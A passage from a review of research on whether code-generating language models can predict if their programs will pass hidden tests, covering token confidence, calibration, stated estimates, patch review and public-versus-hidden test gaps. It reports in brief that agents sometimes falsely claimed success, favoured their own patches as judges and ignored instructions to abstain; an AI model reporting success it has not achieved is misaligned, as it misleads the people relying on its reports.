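| BigCodeBench | CodeLlama | 6.5% | 0.943 | 0.956 |
| BigCodeBench | DeepSeek-Coder | 20.6% | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| BigCodeBench | OpenCoder | 23.8% | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.2% | 0.897 | 0.920 |

Over all programs, mean confidence stays between 0.89 and 0.96 in every row, while the pass rate ranges from 6.5% to 78%. Confidence exceeds the pass rate by about 0.17 for OpenCoder on HumanEval+ and 0.89 for CodeLlama on BigCodeBench. Most of the difference between these two gaps comes from how hard the tasks are for the model, because confidence barely changes with difficulty.

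The small differences between passing and failing programs may still help with ranking, because the scores are tightly clustered. CodeLlama's difference of 0.006 on HumanEval+ is nearly half a standard deviation. On BigCodeBench, however, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder assign higher token probabilities to their failing programs than to their passing ones. The gap is larger for the tenth of each program's tokens with the lowest probabilities. For CodeLlama, these tokens average 0.730 in failing programs and 0.602 in passing ones.

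Using only a model's most confident programs would therefore raise the pass rate for some models and tasks and lower it for others. On MBPP+, CodeLlama's pass rate rises from 46% overall to 66% among its most confident tenth, and Qwen2.5-Coder's rises from 66% to 80% among its most confident quarter. OpenCoder, the most accurate of the four, doesn't improve, with a pass rate of 71% both overall and in the top tenth, and 67% in the top quarter. On BigCodeBench, none of CodeLlama's most confident quarter passes, although a random quarter would contain about 19 passing programs. None of Qwen2.5-Coder's most confident tenth passes either.

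The cause of the reversal is unclear because Rathnasuriya and Yang do not classify the failures. It occurs in the two models with the lowest pass rates, and Qwen2.5-Coder's 8.2% is surprisingly low for a model that comes within seven points of OpenCoder on the other two benchmarks. Repetitive or badly formatted output could have high token probabilities and still fail every time. In that case, the reversal would be weak evidence about logic errors.

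### Attempts to find a better score

Rathnasuriya and Yang also compared 17 scores based on the generated code, using HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They left out BigCodeBench because several models had too few passing programs. The scores include entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens), disagreement among up to ten sampled programs, and ratings by another model. For each model and benchmark, the best of the 17 had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a developer would have to pick a score before seeing the results. A measure of how strongly the code depends on the prompt reached 0.681 for Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval+, but only 0.503 for OpenCoder on the same tasks.

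Six further scores use only the prompt, before the model has written any code. One of them, the entropy of the first generated token, reached an AUROC of 0.70 for CodeLlama on HumanEval+, higher than any of the 17 scores in any setting. Because this score is computed before any code exists, it can at most indicate that a task is likely to be hard for the model, not that the code contains a mistake. On MBPP+ its AUROC was 0.47, no better than chance.

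Task difficulty may also explain much of the other scores' success. Each task contributes one program, so the AUROC compares programs written for different tasks. A score that tracks difficulty will do well on this measure even if it doesn't separate right from wrong solutions to the same task. A developer choosing among several candidate programs for one task needs a score that does separate them.

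Token entropy is a similarly weak predictor of passing in smaller models. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) found correlations of −0.22 to −0.42 between mean token entropy and passing in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They also regenerated programs flagged by a low-compute uncertainty score read from the model's internal state. This lowered pass@1 by 3 to 10 percentage points in five of six configurations. The score flagged many correct programs, and the replacements were often wrong.

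### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a model to follow requests. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared the base and tuned versions of OpenCoder and DeepSeek-Coder on MBPP+ to see how tuning affects confidence. Tuning raised OpenCoder's mean confidence in failing programs from 0.8685 to 0.9224, and confidence in passing programs rose by a similar amount. OpenCoder's confidence did not separate passing from failing programs any better after tuning, as the AUROC went from 0.523 to 0.509. The 95% interval for the change is −0.091 to 0.065, so a moderate gain or loss remains possible.

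DeepSeek-Coder's confidence in its failing programs also rose after tuning, but so did its AUROC, from 0.439 to 0.565 (interval for the change, 0.045 to 0.209). The programs it was more confident in had been slightly more likely to fail before tuning and were slightly more likely to pass afterwards. A confidence threshold chosen for one version of a model may therefore be useless or harmful for the next.

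### Rescaling token confidence

If confidence is too high across the board, a developer can correct it using past programs whose test results are known. The usual method is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to those results:

estimated probability of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

When a is positive, the formula keeps the programs in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. When the score contains little information, the fitted a is close to zero and the formula gives every program a probability close to the overall pass rate. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse". The ECE is then close to zero, as it is for any constant guess at the pass rate.

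The newer study found nearly this collapse. Platt scaling cut the Brier score of CodeLlama's mean token confidence on MBPP+ from 0.459 to 0.248, but always guessing the 46% pass rate also scores 0.248, so the skill score was about 0.001. On BigCodeBench, the Brier score fell from 0.856 to 0.061, again with a skill score of about 0.001. Isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never decreases, did little better. Across both benchmarks, four models and four confidence or entropy scores, the highest skill score was 0.041.

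Rescaling helped more in some of Spiess and colleagues' tests. After Platt scaling, Codex's mean token probability had a skill of 0.14 on HumanEval and 0.12 on MBPP. For GPT-3.5 and CodeGen2, the skill was between −0.02 and 0.03, similar to the newer results. On line completion, which Rathnasuriya and Yang did not test, all three models reached 0.07 to 0.09.

The product of token probabilities worked better than the mean for GPT-3.5, with a skill of 0.15 on HumanEval and 0.07 on MBPP. Longer programs have smaller products, but program length alone had almost no skill, so the product's skill did not simply come from length. Rathnasuriya and Yang rescaled only averages, taken over either all of a program's tokens or the least certain tenth, so they may have missed some of the signal in the product.

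Rescaling also needs new data when the task changes. Spiess and colleagues found that it could take more than 64 programs with known results to get any positive skill. When they fitted the formula to line completions and applied it to whole functions, the average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28, which is much worse than guessing the pass rate every time.

An earlier short paper by Rathnasuriya and Yang, *When to Answer and When to Defer* (2026), reports more optimistic results. They gave wrong programs extra weight when fitting the Platt formula and got a Brier score of 0.172 for CodeLlama on MBPP+, compared with 0.248 for ordinary Platt scaling and 0.215 for isotonic regression. At a pass rate of 46%, 0.172 would be a skill of about 0.3. The weighting is unlikely to explain such a large gain, because it does not reorder the programs, and isotonic regression already finds the non-decreasing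 curve with the smallest squared error on the data used to fit it. A different underlying score or a different split of the data may be responsible, but the paper does not describe either in detail.

In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang studied a related task, applying three rescaling methods to seven models that classify code as defective or vulnerable. Rescaling often improved calibration scores but did not consistently help a system decide which predictions to accept and which to pass to a person.

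### Retries, refusals and internal states

Since rescaling cannot identify the wrong programs, Rathnasuriya and Yang also tried generating 50 programs for each of the 378 MBPP+ tasks. CodeLlama produced no correct program for about 90 tasks, DeepSeek-Coder for about 57, and each of the other two models for 45 to 50. A model either solved a task reliably or never solved it in most cases, and this uneven difficulty makes repeated attempts less useful than an average pass rate suggests. Even when one of the 50 programs was correct, the hidden tests were needed to find it.

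Rathnasuriya and Yang also told the models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know". The penalty was heavy for wrong answers and zero for refusals. OpenCoder still answered a task that asks whether a number is the difference of two squares, and its program checked for a sum of two squares instead. For example, 7 is a difference of two squares (16 − 9) but not a sum of two squares. Rathnasuriya and Yang saw the same behaviour in the other models, but they give no refusal rates, so it is unclear how often the instruction failed.

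A model internally represents each token as a long list of numbers, and effective rank estimates how many independent directions those lists spread over. In CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, failing HumanEval+ programs had a higher effective rank than passing ones in many of the middle and later layers. These internal representations may therefore contain information about errors that the token probabilities do not reveal. But longer programs can also have a higher effective rank, and the study does not measure how accurately effective rank predicts failure.

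### Uncertainty in particular tokens and lines

An average over the whole program may hide the few tokens that matter. In *Code Is More Than Text*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) averaged the entropy of only the five most uncertain tokens, because one wrong operator can break a program. For Qwen3-14B, this score had an AUROC of 0.813 on introductory problems from APPS, a collection of programming-contest tasks, and 0.729 on HumanEval. On MBPP its AUROC was only 0.570, close to the weak results of Rathnasuriya and Yang on MBPP+.

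The type of token that is uncertain also matters. Shi and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.716 using entropy from code tokens alone, but 0.375 using comments alone. A model can phrase a comment in many ways without affecting the program, so including comments adds misleading uncertainty to the score.

The probability of the least likely token can be informative when a model edits existing code. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. On bug fixes, the minimum token probability was better than the averages at ranking correct edits above incorrect ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, 33% of the fixes were correct, so always predicting 33% would give a Brier score of about 0.22, where lower is better. After Platt scaling, the minimum scored 0.16, nearly 30% lower than that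 baseline, while the average scored 0.21.

These fixes counted as correct only if they matched the developer's text exactly. When a model spreads probability over several wordings of a fix, it is less likely to match that text, even if the fix's logic is sound. This makes exact matches easier to predict from token probabilities than test results are. For security fixes, the rank correlation between minimum probability and correctness was 0.08 to 0.31 when "correct" meant moving closer to the developer's text, but only 0.00 to 0.18 when it meant passing a static analysis tool, which checks code without running it. On edits requested by code reviewers, the averages ranked better than the minimum. The researchers suggest that such requests often allow several good edits, so a low probability need not signal a mistake.

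A developer would also benefit from knowing which lines to check. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) had stronger models repair failing programs written by GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with as few changes as possible, then tested how well different scores predicted which lines the repair would change. Some failures were very local. Repairs to GPT-4o's programs changed an average of 16% of the tokens on HumanEval+ and 46% on LiveCodeBench, so many of the LiveCodeBench programs had no single decisive mistake to find.

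Token probability poorly predicted which lines needed repair. The lowest token probability in each line gave an AUROC of 0.61 for GPT-4o and a skill of 0.03 after Platt scaling. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the figures were 0.55 and 0.01. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal states, did much better. It had a skill of 0.19 on GPT-4o's code, using the internal states of a separate model with only 0.5 billion parameters. But Gros and Devanbu had trained and tested the probe on programs from the same four benchmarks, whose error rates differ widely, so some of its skill may have come from recognising the type of task.

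On the held-out benchmark RepoCod, which consists of functions from popular GitHub projects, the probe had a skill of only 0.08. Comparing GPT-4o's program with five more samples, and trusting the parts that most of the samples kept, had a skill of 0.19, while token probability had 0.04. Comparing samples was therefore the most useful of the three methods on realistic code, but it requires five extra generations for every program checked.

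## Experiments that ask the model for its chance of success

Many commercial models don't expose token probabilities, but researchers can ask any model for its chance of success. They have done this before the model starts a task, while it works and after it finishes. The estimates are nearly always too high. They usually rank tasks better than random guessing, though how much better varies a lot between studies.

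### Predictions before any code exists

Barkan and colleagues showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families each of the 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks and asked for the percentage chance of solving it in a single attempt. They warned each model that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake, and told it to answer with only a number. The model wrote the program in response to a separate request. If a model could reason before answering, the researchers set its reasoning budget to zero so that it could not solve the task in hidden reasoning before predicting the result.

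Every model's average stated confidence was higher than its actual success rate. Most models still distinguished the tasks they would solve from those they would fail better than chance. More capable models were not reliably better at predicting their own success. Within the Claude family, the stated-confidence gap shrank and the AUROC rose with general ability, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Most Claude models also had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

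These results may not carry over to models that reason before they answer. Reasoning seems to help when a model predicts what a given piece of code will do. *Open the Oyster* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-Reasoner's calibration error on input and output prediction was less than half that of DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason first. But a model can check such predictions by tracing a short program line by line, which it can't do for hidden tests.

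### Contracts with a price for failure

Barkan and colleagues used their one-dollar contracts to test whether models act on their predictions and learn from failure. Each run offered a model nine contracts, one at a time, each for one BigCodeBench task. For each contract, the model stated its probability of success and whether it accepted. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether the code had passed. The researchers drew tasks from two pools, 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and used all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks to make the odds even. A model that accepts every contract or none makes no money on average, while one that perfectly distinguishes solvable from unsolvable tasks makes 50 cents per contract offered.

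Failures reduced the models' confidence less than they should have. At the ninth contract, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, which is the right share. Its profit rose although its AUROC did not, meaning it had become stricter without getting better at ranking the tasks. This can be profitable. For example, if 65% of the tasks in the upper half of a model's ranking are solvable, accepting only those earns $0.65 − $0.35 = $0.30 per accepted contract, or $0.15 per contract offered.

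The instructions told the models that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence, and that they should be more careful afterwards. Sonnet's improvement may therefore partly reflect good instruction-following. GPT-4.1 failed to adjust even with this hint.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their inflated estimates. For each level of accumulated profit w, they looked for the cut-off probability c that best separated accepted from declined contracts, and nearly all decisions fell on the expected side of it. A rational agent whose estimate equals its cut-off should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If u(w) is the value it places on a total profit of w dollars, then

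c × u(w + 1) + (1 − c) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose u(0) is 0, u(1) is 1 and the cut-off at zero profit is 0.7. Then u(−1) is −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, so losing a dollar matters more than twice as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, which helps explain why a small drop in stated confidence could greatly reduce the number of contracts a model accepted.

The researchers also checked that u rises with profit, as it should for a rational agent, but this is weak evidence of rationality because the equation guarantees it for any cut-offs between 0 and 1. The consistent cut-offs are better evidence, but the model wrote its probability and then its decision in one line, so it may have chosen the decision to fit the probability. The stated probabilities still predicted the decisions, and models that overrated their chances accepted too many contracts.

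### Estimates for patches to real projects

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks instead of single functions. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. In the first condition, the agent gave its estimate before the attempt and saw only the issue and the repository. In the second, it gave its estimate after reviewing the finished patch in the modified repository. In the third, it looked for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

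| Model and true pass rate | When and how asked | Mean estimate | ECE | AUROC | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before the work | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| | After, standard review | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 | −0.8 |
| | After, bug-finding review | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before the work | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 | −3.5 |
| | After, standard review | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 | −2.8 |
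| | After, bug-finding review | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before the work | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 | −0.7 |
| | After, standard review | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 | −0.8 |
| | After, bug-finding review | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 | −0.3 |

The skill scores are calculated from the reported Brier scores and pass rates. All nine are negative, so using the model's average pass rate as the forecast for every task would have been more accurate than using the model's own estimates. Most of the errors were overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failing patches were 70% or higher, while 11% of those for passing patches were below 30%.

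For all three models, the standard review had a lower AUROC than the estimate made before any patch existed, even though the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention to how the code looks and away from what makes the task hard. One task involved a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on an exact Chromium setting name that it couldn't look up. After seeing a patch whose logic seemed sound, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

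The statistical evidence for this effect is weak. For Claude, the 95% interval for the AUROC is 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after, and GPT's two intervals overlap even more. None of the differences is significant, and Gemini's is only 0.02. All three are in the same direction, but that would happen by chance one time in four. Some patches may also have failed because of details that no reviewer could have inferred, since tests in benchmarks of this kind can require more than the task description specifies. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) addresses this problem.

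Larger samples confirm that models accept many bad patches, but they do not show that reading a patch is useless. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), models judged patches that 35 agents had written for 250 SWE-bench Verified issues. For the median agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the failing patches and Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted 66%. The judges accepted failing patches more often when stronger agents had written them. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of wrong submissions as a reviewer.

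In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) obtained much better discrimination than Kaddour and colleagues. They had models state their confidence after finishing each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems and about 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

| Model | LiveCodeBench pass rate | ECE | AUROC | SWE-bench Verified pass rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 0.26 | 0.69 | 31% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
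| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89% | 0.11 | 0.59 | 58% | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 0.17 | 0.74 | 40% | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% | 0.06 | 0.79 | 59% | 0.11 | 0.79 |

The AUROC of 0.70 to 0.83 on SWE-bench Verified is well above the 0.51 to 0.58 for standard review on SWE-bench Pro. The cause is unclear because the models, prompts and task difficulty all differ. Still, the SWE-bench Pro results don't show that models in general are unable to tell good patches from bad ones.

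Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether models overrate code because it is their own. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's patches 51%, a statistically significant difference. Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. Kaddour and colleagues interpret the GPT result as self-preference, but GPT may have written better or more convincing patches, since both judges rated its patches higher and they passed more often over the full 100 tasks. Both judges were also overconfident about the other model's patches, so self-preference can't fully explain the gap. The experiment, with 25 tasks and two judges, is too small to show how much self-preference contributes.

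### Asking for bugs instead of approval

The bug-finding prompt told the reviewer to explore the surrounding code, look for problems such as edge cases and ways the patch could fail, and report them before giving an estimate. This took an average of 23.4 steps and cost $0.52 per patch, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for a standard review. The bug-finding reviewer sometimes found real faults. One was in the OpenLibrary patch that got 85% from one reviewer and 25% from the other. The patch was meant to make a new identifier available in search results, but a later function would still leave the identifier out.

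Bug-finding lowered the ECE for all three models, but that alone doesn't show that the reviewers found more bugs. Pass rates were between 22% and 35% and the estimates were far higher, so a reviewer could have improved its calibration by subtracting ten points from every estimate. Bug-finding adds information only if it lowers confidence more for failing patches than for passing ones, so Kaddour and colleagues measured the drop for each group.

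| Model | Drop on passing patches | Drop on failing patches | p-value for the difference | AUROC, standard to bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.58 to 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.55 to 0.64 |

For GPT, the drop was almost uniform. Platt scaling of the standard estimates gave much better calibration than bug-finding, with an ECE of 0.01 compared with 0.30. It also avoids the longer review, though it needs past results. But as with token confidence, the rescaled estimates were probably all close to the overall pass rate, because the AUROC was only 0.58.

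For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failing patches, which suggests that they learned something about whether the patches worked by searching for bugs. Neither difference is statistically significant, so a larger trial could still find no benefit. The three models also agreed less often under bug-finding. When they predicted success or failure before the work, all three made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, and 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Under bug-finding, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct.

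Combining estimates again showed that a method can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. Taking the higher of the estimates from before and after the work gave AUROCs of 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude, the best of any method for those models, but also their largest stated-confidence gaps, 0.44 and 0.46. Taking the lower estimate reduced the gaps to 0.29 and 0.26 and the AUROCs to 0.57 and 0.54.

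### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in another

Both research groups also asked the models for estimates during the work. Barkan and colleagues found that every Claude Sonnet model they tested became more overconfident as it progressed through SWE-bench Verified tasks. Kaddour and colleagues found that average confidence fell between the 25% and 75% points of a run, from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5. These results seem to conflict, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

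| | Barkan and colleagues | Kaddour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the estimate | The agent doing the work | A separate agent on the same model |
| What it was judging | Its own run, with a count of tool calls used | Another agent's partial run, including any signs of confusion |
| When | After every tool call, up to 70, and after submission | At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps |
| Tasks | 499 from SWE-bench Verified | 100 from SWE-bench Pro |
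| Claude models | Several, including Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |

Timing may explain much of the conflict. An outside agent that reads three quarters of a run sees an unfinished fix, which may partly explain a low estimate. The reviewer's average estimate for Claude's patches rose from 17% at the 75% point to 61% when it saw the finished patches. Barkan and colleagues kept using an agent's last estimate for all later steps once it had submitted its work, so their averages for late steps include many runs that had already ended. In both studies, Claude models were more confident about finished work than about work in progress.

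It may also matter who gives the estimate. A working agent knows what it plans to do next and has its earlier estimates in the conversation, while an observer has to infer the plan. This difference seems to matter little once the work is finished. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's confidence in its own SWE-bench Verified solution with the rating from a fresh call to the same model, and the AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other for all four models. A direct test would ask the worker and an observer at the same point in the same run, but neither Barkan and colleagues nor Kaddour and colleagues did this.

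The studies agree more on discrimination. The Sonnet models' AUROC improved early in a task and then fell below its starting value, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail, but eventually caught up. Opus 4.5's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, and its confidence dropped slightly more on successful runs than on failed ones (0.46 against 0.38). Stopping its runs whenever confidence fell would therefore have been about as likely to stop a successful run as a failed one. Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, and most of the OpenAI models that Barkan and colleagues tested also improved as they worked.

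Barkan and colleagues told the agents that estimating their chance of success accurately mattered more than succeeding at the task. All ten models still remained overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked. The reasoning models, including o1 and Sonnet 4.5, were no better calibrated than the others.

### Unfamiliar languages and insecure code

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overrate their ability. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tests six models for the same pattern with multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 overrated themselves more, and models were generally more overconfident about rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog than about Python or JavaScript.

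A model that reports the same confidence for every language would produce this pattern, so no special psychological explanation is needed. If it reports 80% confidence throughout but answers 90% of Python questions and 40% of COBOL questions correctly, it is underconfident by 10 points in Python and overconfident by 40 in COBOL. The paper's correlations are also hard to interpret. Several use the difference between two kinds of confidence score instead of confidence minus accuracy. The values for six models and for 37 languages are identical, including the p-values, which suggests an error. The paper describes the effect as much weaker for code generation in eight languages, so it provides little evidence about how models judge programs they have written.

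Siddiq and colleagues asked three models to state the chance that their code worked and, separately, the chance that it was secure. Each model wrote 12,000 programs for 100 Python tasks designed to elicit specific vulnerabilities. The average stated chance that the code worked was too high by about 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.43 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.77 for Qwen3-Coder-Next. For security, the average was too high by about 0.40, 0.07 and 0.20, in the same order. Another table in the paper gives larger security gaps of about 0.46, 0.24 and 0.41, but these are still smaller than the gaps for whether the code worked.

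The security figures partly reflect the wording of the question. Siddiq and colleagues told the model to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but counted a program as secure only if it passed them and resisted the attack. A model that answered the question perfectly could therefore look overconfident if its code failed the functional tests.

The same models were overconfident more often when they had to patch known vulnerabilities in real projects, on 125 tasks in four languages. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of all outputs that were insecure but rated at least 80% likely to be secure rose from 17% on the single functions to 83% on the patches. For Gemini it rose from 10% to 70%, and for Qwen from 9% to 74%. More than 80% of each model's single functions were already insecure, so most of the increase must have come from the models giving high ratings to a much larger share of their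 insecure code. One possible reason is that the patching tasks described the vulnerability, so the models may have rated any patch aimed at it as likely to be secure.

### Evidence on newer models

No published experiment appears to have asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or any later OpenAI or Anthropic model for the probability that its code will pass hidden tests. *K-Bench* (2026) gives the release dates of those two models as 9 and 24 July 2026. The nearest evidence on them comes from *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), in which agents rebuilt programs from a compiled version and its documentation. The agents then answered "How well did you do?" with a score from 0 to 100, without seeing the hidden tests. That score is closer to an estimate of the share of tests passed than to a probability of passing them all.

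GPT-5.6 Sol consistently rated itself too high, and on several runs it rated itself in the mid-90s when its hidden-test score was below 50%. Opus 5 usually rated itself too low, typically by more than 10 points. However, it had little room to overrate itself, because its average score was 96.8% and even a perfect self-rating every time would have been only about 3 points too high on average. On a harder task, rebuilding the PHP interpreter, both models rated themselves at around 70%, but their hidden-test scores were 7% and 14.5%.

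The earlier Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their performance by an average of 20 points on the same benchmark. However, the request for a score was part of their original task, and their hidden-test scores were much lower, at 65.1% and 60.5%. The change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is therefore weak evidence that newer models estimate their performance more accurately.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked open models to estimate their probability of success before taking any action. The models worked as agents on command-line tasks, such as configuring systems or repairing code.

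| Model | Gap on OpenThoughts-TBLite | Gap on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

GLM-5.2, by far the strongest of the three models, had the smallest gap. But its Brier score of 0.21 on the first benchmark was slightly worse than the 0.20 or less it would have scored by always predicting its 73% pass rate. On one task about a server with token authentication, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts while Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32.

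Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematics problems that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. It estimated its chance at 62% on average and resolved 10% of the problems. Choosing problems by their high estimates probably widened this gap, because it favours those the model has overestimated its chance of resolving.

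In *AutoformBench* (2026), by contrast, agents wrote proofs in Lean, where a computer can check every step. Their final reports of "solved" or "unsolved" matched an independent check in 2,959 of 2,969 cases, and all ten errors were false claims of success. These agents had much less need to guess, because Lean's checker either accepts or rejects a proof. Most programs have no comparable check, only tests that cover some of the possible inputs.

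## Comparisons of public tests with hidden tests

Researchers can count false acceptances by running each finished program on both the visible and the hidden tests, without asking the model how confident it is. Systems nearly always do better on the tests they can see. It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from relying on the visible tests, partly because the hidden tests are often harder.

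Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, define an "evaluation gap" as the probability that a program passes the visible tests minus the probability that it passes hidden tests of the same specification. Programs that pass both sets cancel out, so

evaluation gap = P(passes only the visible tests) − P(passes only the hidden tests)

The last term is close to zero when the hidden tests are stricter than the public tests. The evaluation gap then equals the gap that Silva and Perera measure, which is the number of false acceptances as a share of all problems.

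### A framework that stops when the public tests pass

Islam, Ali and Parvez (2025), in *CODESIM*, describe a framework, CodeSIM, in which a language model acts in turn as planner, coder and debugger. It works as follows:

1. The planner writes out one similar problem with its solution, then a plan for the actual problem.
2. It works through the plan on a sample input without running any code. If its result differs from the expected output, it revises the plan.
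3. The coder turns the plan into a program, and the framework runs the program on the public tests. If the program passes them all, the framework returns it as the final answer.
4. If the program fails, the debugger traces it step by step on a failing input, looks for the error and changes the code. The framework then runs the public tests again.
5. After a set number of failed repairs, the planner starts again with a new plan.

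For simple tasks, Islam and colleagues let CodeSIM make up to five plans and repair each plan's program up to five times, so it can try as many as 30 programs on a problem. It stops at the first program that passes every public test. HumanEval has fewer than three public examples per problem on average, so a wrong program has a fair chance of being accepted on each attempt, as in the retry calculations for weak tests.

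Islam and colleagues report CodeSIM's scores on both the original HumanEval tests and HumanEval+. The table compares CodeSIM with asking the same model for a program directly, to show the effect on the programs that remain wrong. The last column divides the drop from the first score to the second by the share of programs that fail HumanEval+.

| Model | Method | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Drop, in points | Wrong programs that pass the original tests |
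|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Direct | 71.3% | 67.1% | 4.2 | 13% |
| ChatGPT | CodeSIM | 86.0% | 73.2% | 12.8 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | Direct | 90.2% | 82.3% | 7.9 | 45% |
| GPT-4o | CodeSIM | 95.1% | 87.2% | 7.9 | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct | 42.1% | 39.0% | 3.1 | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CodeSIM | 79.9% | 61.2% | 18.7 | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Direct | 57.3% | 52.4% | 4.9 | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | CodeSIM | 90.2% | 76.2% | 14.0 | 59% |

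CodeSIM produced more correct programs with every model, but its wrong programs were also much more likely to pass the original tests, because CodeSIM had already repaired or replaced many programs with obvious faults. With ChatGPT, CodeSIM appears to gain nearly 15 points on the original tests, but only 6 on HumanEval+.

These percentages are approximate. GPT-4, which the table leaves out, has a higher direct score on HumanEval+ (81.7%) than on HumanEval (80.1%). The same programs could not produce both scores, so some of the published figures probably come from different runs.

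Better public tests help CodeSIM. When Islam and colleagues added five correct examples to each HumanEval problem, its score with ChatGPT rose from 86% to 89%. Adding tests that ChatGPT wrote itself lowered the score to 78%.

### A framework that never runs its code

Silva and Perera propose DryRUN, an alternative that uses no public tests and never runs the program. The model writes a plan, revises it twice without feedback and turns it into code. It then invents an input, traces the code on that input, updates the plan and rewrites the code. It does this twice, whether or not the trace reveals a fault, then polishes the code and returns it.

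A comparison of DryRUN with CodeSIM used 80 LiveCodeBench problems published after March 2025, of which 18 were easy, 25 medium and 37 hard. Two models, gpt-5-mini and gemini-3-flash, attempted every problem three times with each method. The table gives the average share of problems solved on the hidden tests.

| Method | gpt-5-mini, all | gpt-5-mini, hard | gemini-3-flash, all | gemini-3-flash, hard |
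|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, with examples | 40.8% | 20.7% | 60.4% | 41.4% |
| Direct, without examples | 46.3% | 27.9% | 62.9% | 41.4% |
| CodeSIM | 64.2% | 41.4% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| DryRUN | 67.5% | 53.2% | 69.6% | 49.6% |

On the hard problems, CodeSIM had the largest gap of any method with both models. Silva and Perera argue that simple public tests make a framework overconfident in flawed code, and that DryRUN reduces the problem by tracing inputs the model invents. They call this a plausible explanation for DryRUN's results.

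The gemini-3-flash results do not fit this explanation well. CodeSIM had the larger gap but also solved more of the hard problems, 57.7% against 49.6%. A larger gap therefore doesn't mean that a method produces worse code.

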